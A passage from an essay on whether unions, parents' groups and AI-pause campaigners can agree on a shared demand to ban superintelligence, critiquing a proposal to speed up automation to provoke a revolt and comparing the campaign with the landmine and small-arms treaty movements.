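The argument depends on workers losing their jobs quickly. If the losses came gradually, some workers would find new jobs, governments would offer concessions, and many of the rest would blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to oppose policies that reduce the harm to workers, and perhaps even support faster automation.

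They call the strategy "ethically dubious" and defend it mainly as less dubious than allowing accidents, since society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. They also list ways it could backfire. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarians, and tension between states could make a treaty harder to reach. The strategy would also need some people to speed up automation while others organised the people who lost their jobs, without those people finding out. They write that it is an open question whether anyone could keep that secret, and publishing the paper makes it harder. A union that learned its allies had wanted its members out of work would have good reason to leave the coalition.

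They also worry that AI could become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. They answer that investors will not keep paying for better models unless companies earn money from the existing ones, so widespread automation should come first. That is plausible but not certain, because a company can earn a great deal from tools that help employees without replacing them, and investors often pay for profits they expect much later.

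Unions currently want something else. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO described a path on which technology makes work "better and safer", with good union jobs, and asked for enforceable rules and a say for workers from the research stage onwards. On Sterri and Skjelbred's theory, winning such protections would weaken the pressure for a ban, so pause campaigners who followed it would have to hope that their union partners failed to win them. The Future of Life Institute instead backed the unions by signing their letter to Congress, which seems both more decent and more likely to keep their trust.

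### Can they agree on one demand?

The ICBL's members had different missions, but mines hindered all of them, so a ban would help deminers, surgeons and refugee agencies. In the AI coalition, only the groups that fear losing control of AI clearly need companies to stop making it more capable. A parents' group could be satisfied with strict rules on chatbots, and a union with a good contract. Someone who wants national control over AI may care more about which country builds superintelligence than about whether anyone does.

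Small arms are a better comparison than landmines because guns, like AI, have lawful users and a rich industry behind them. In 1998, after the Mine Ban Treaty, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, Oxfam and others founded a network on small arms. Some members saw guns as a human rights problem, some saw them as a development problem, and others wanted to prevent wars. They also disagreed about what to ask for, and Human Rights Watch was wary of the American gun lobby. In 2003 Amnesty and Oxfam set up a separate coalition without it. In 2013 the UN adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales between countries but does not ban any gun. If the AI coalition follows that path, it will probably get rules on how companies sell and use AI rather than a pause.

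Partners can also move towards a stricter demand. Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group at first wanted only a moratorium on making and selling cluster munitions, but later campaigned for a complete ban. The ICRC gave up its preference for self-destructing mines. The plaintiffs in San Francisco moved from broad principles to demanding a freeze in eight months.

A prohibition on superintelligence is the obvious shared demand, because most of the partners would give up nothing for it. Teachers and actors, for example, do not need superintelligence for their work. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, almost as many as the 73 per cent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. But partners who give up nothing for a demand may not fight hard for it. The prohibition is also narrower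 than what PauseAI wants, because a company could keep building more capable systems for years while insisting that none of them was superintelligent.

Governments will probably try to satisfy each partner separately. Democrats won back Congress in November 2026, which makes an AI law more likely, and protecting children is the easiest part to pass. In Oslo in 1997, the ICBL's members could refuse an American offer full of exceptions because any exception would have left mines in the ground. A parents' group that rejected a good child-safety law because it didn't ban superintelligence would give up something its members badly need over a danger many of them may not believe in.
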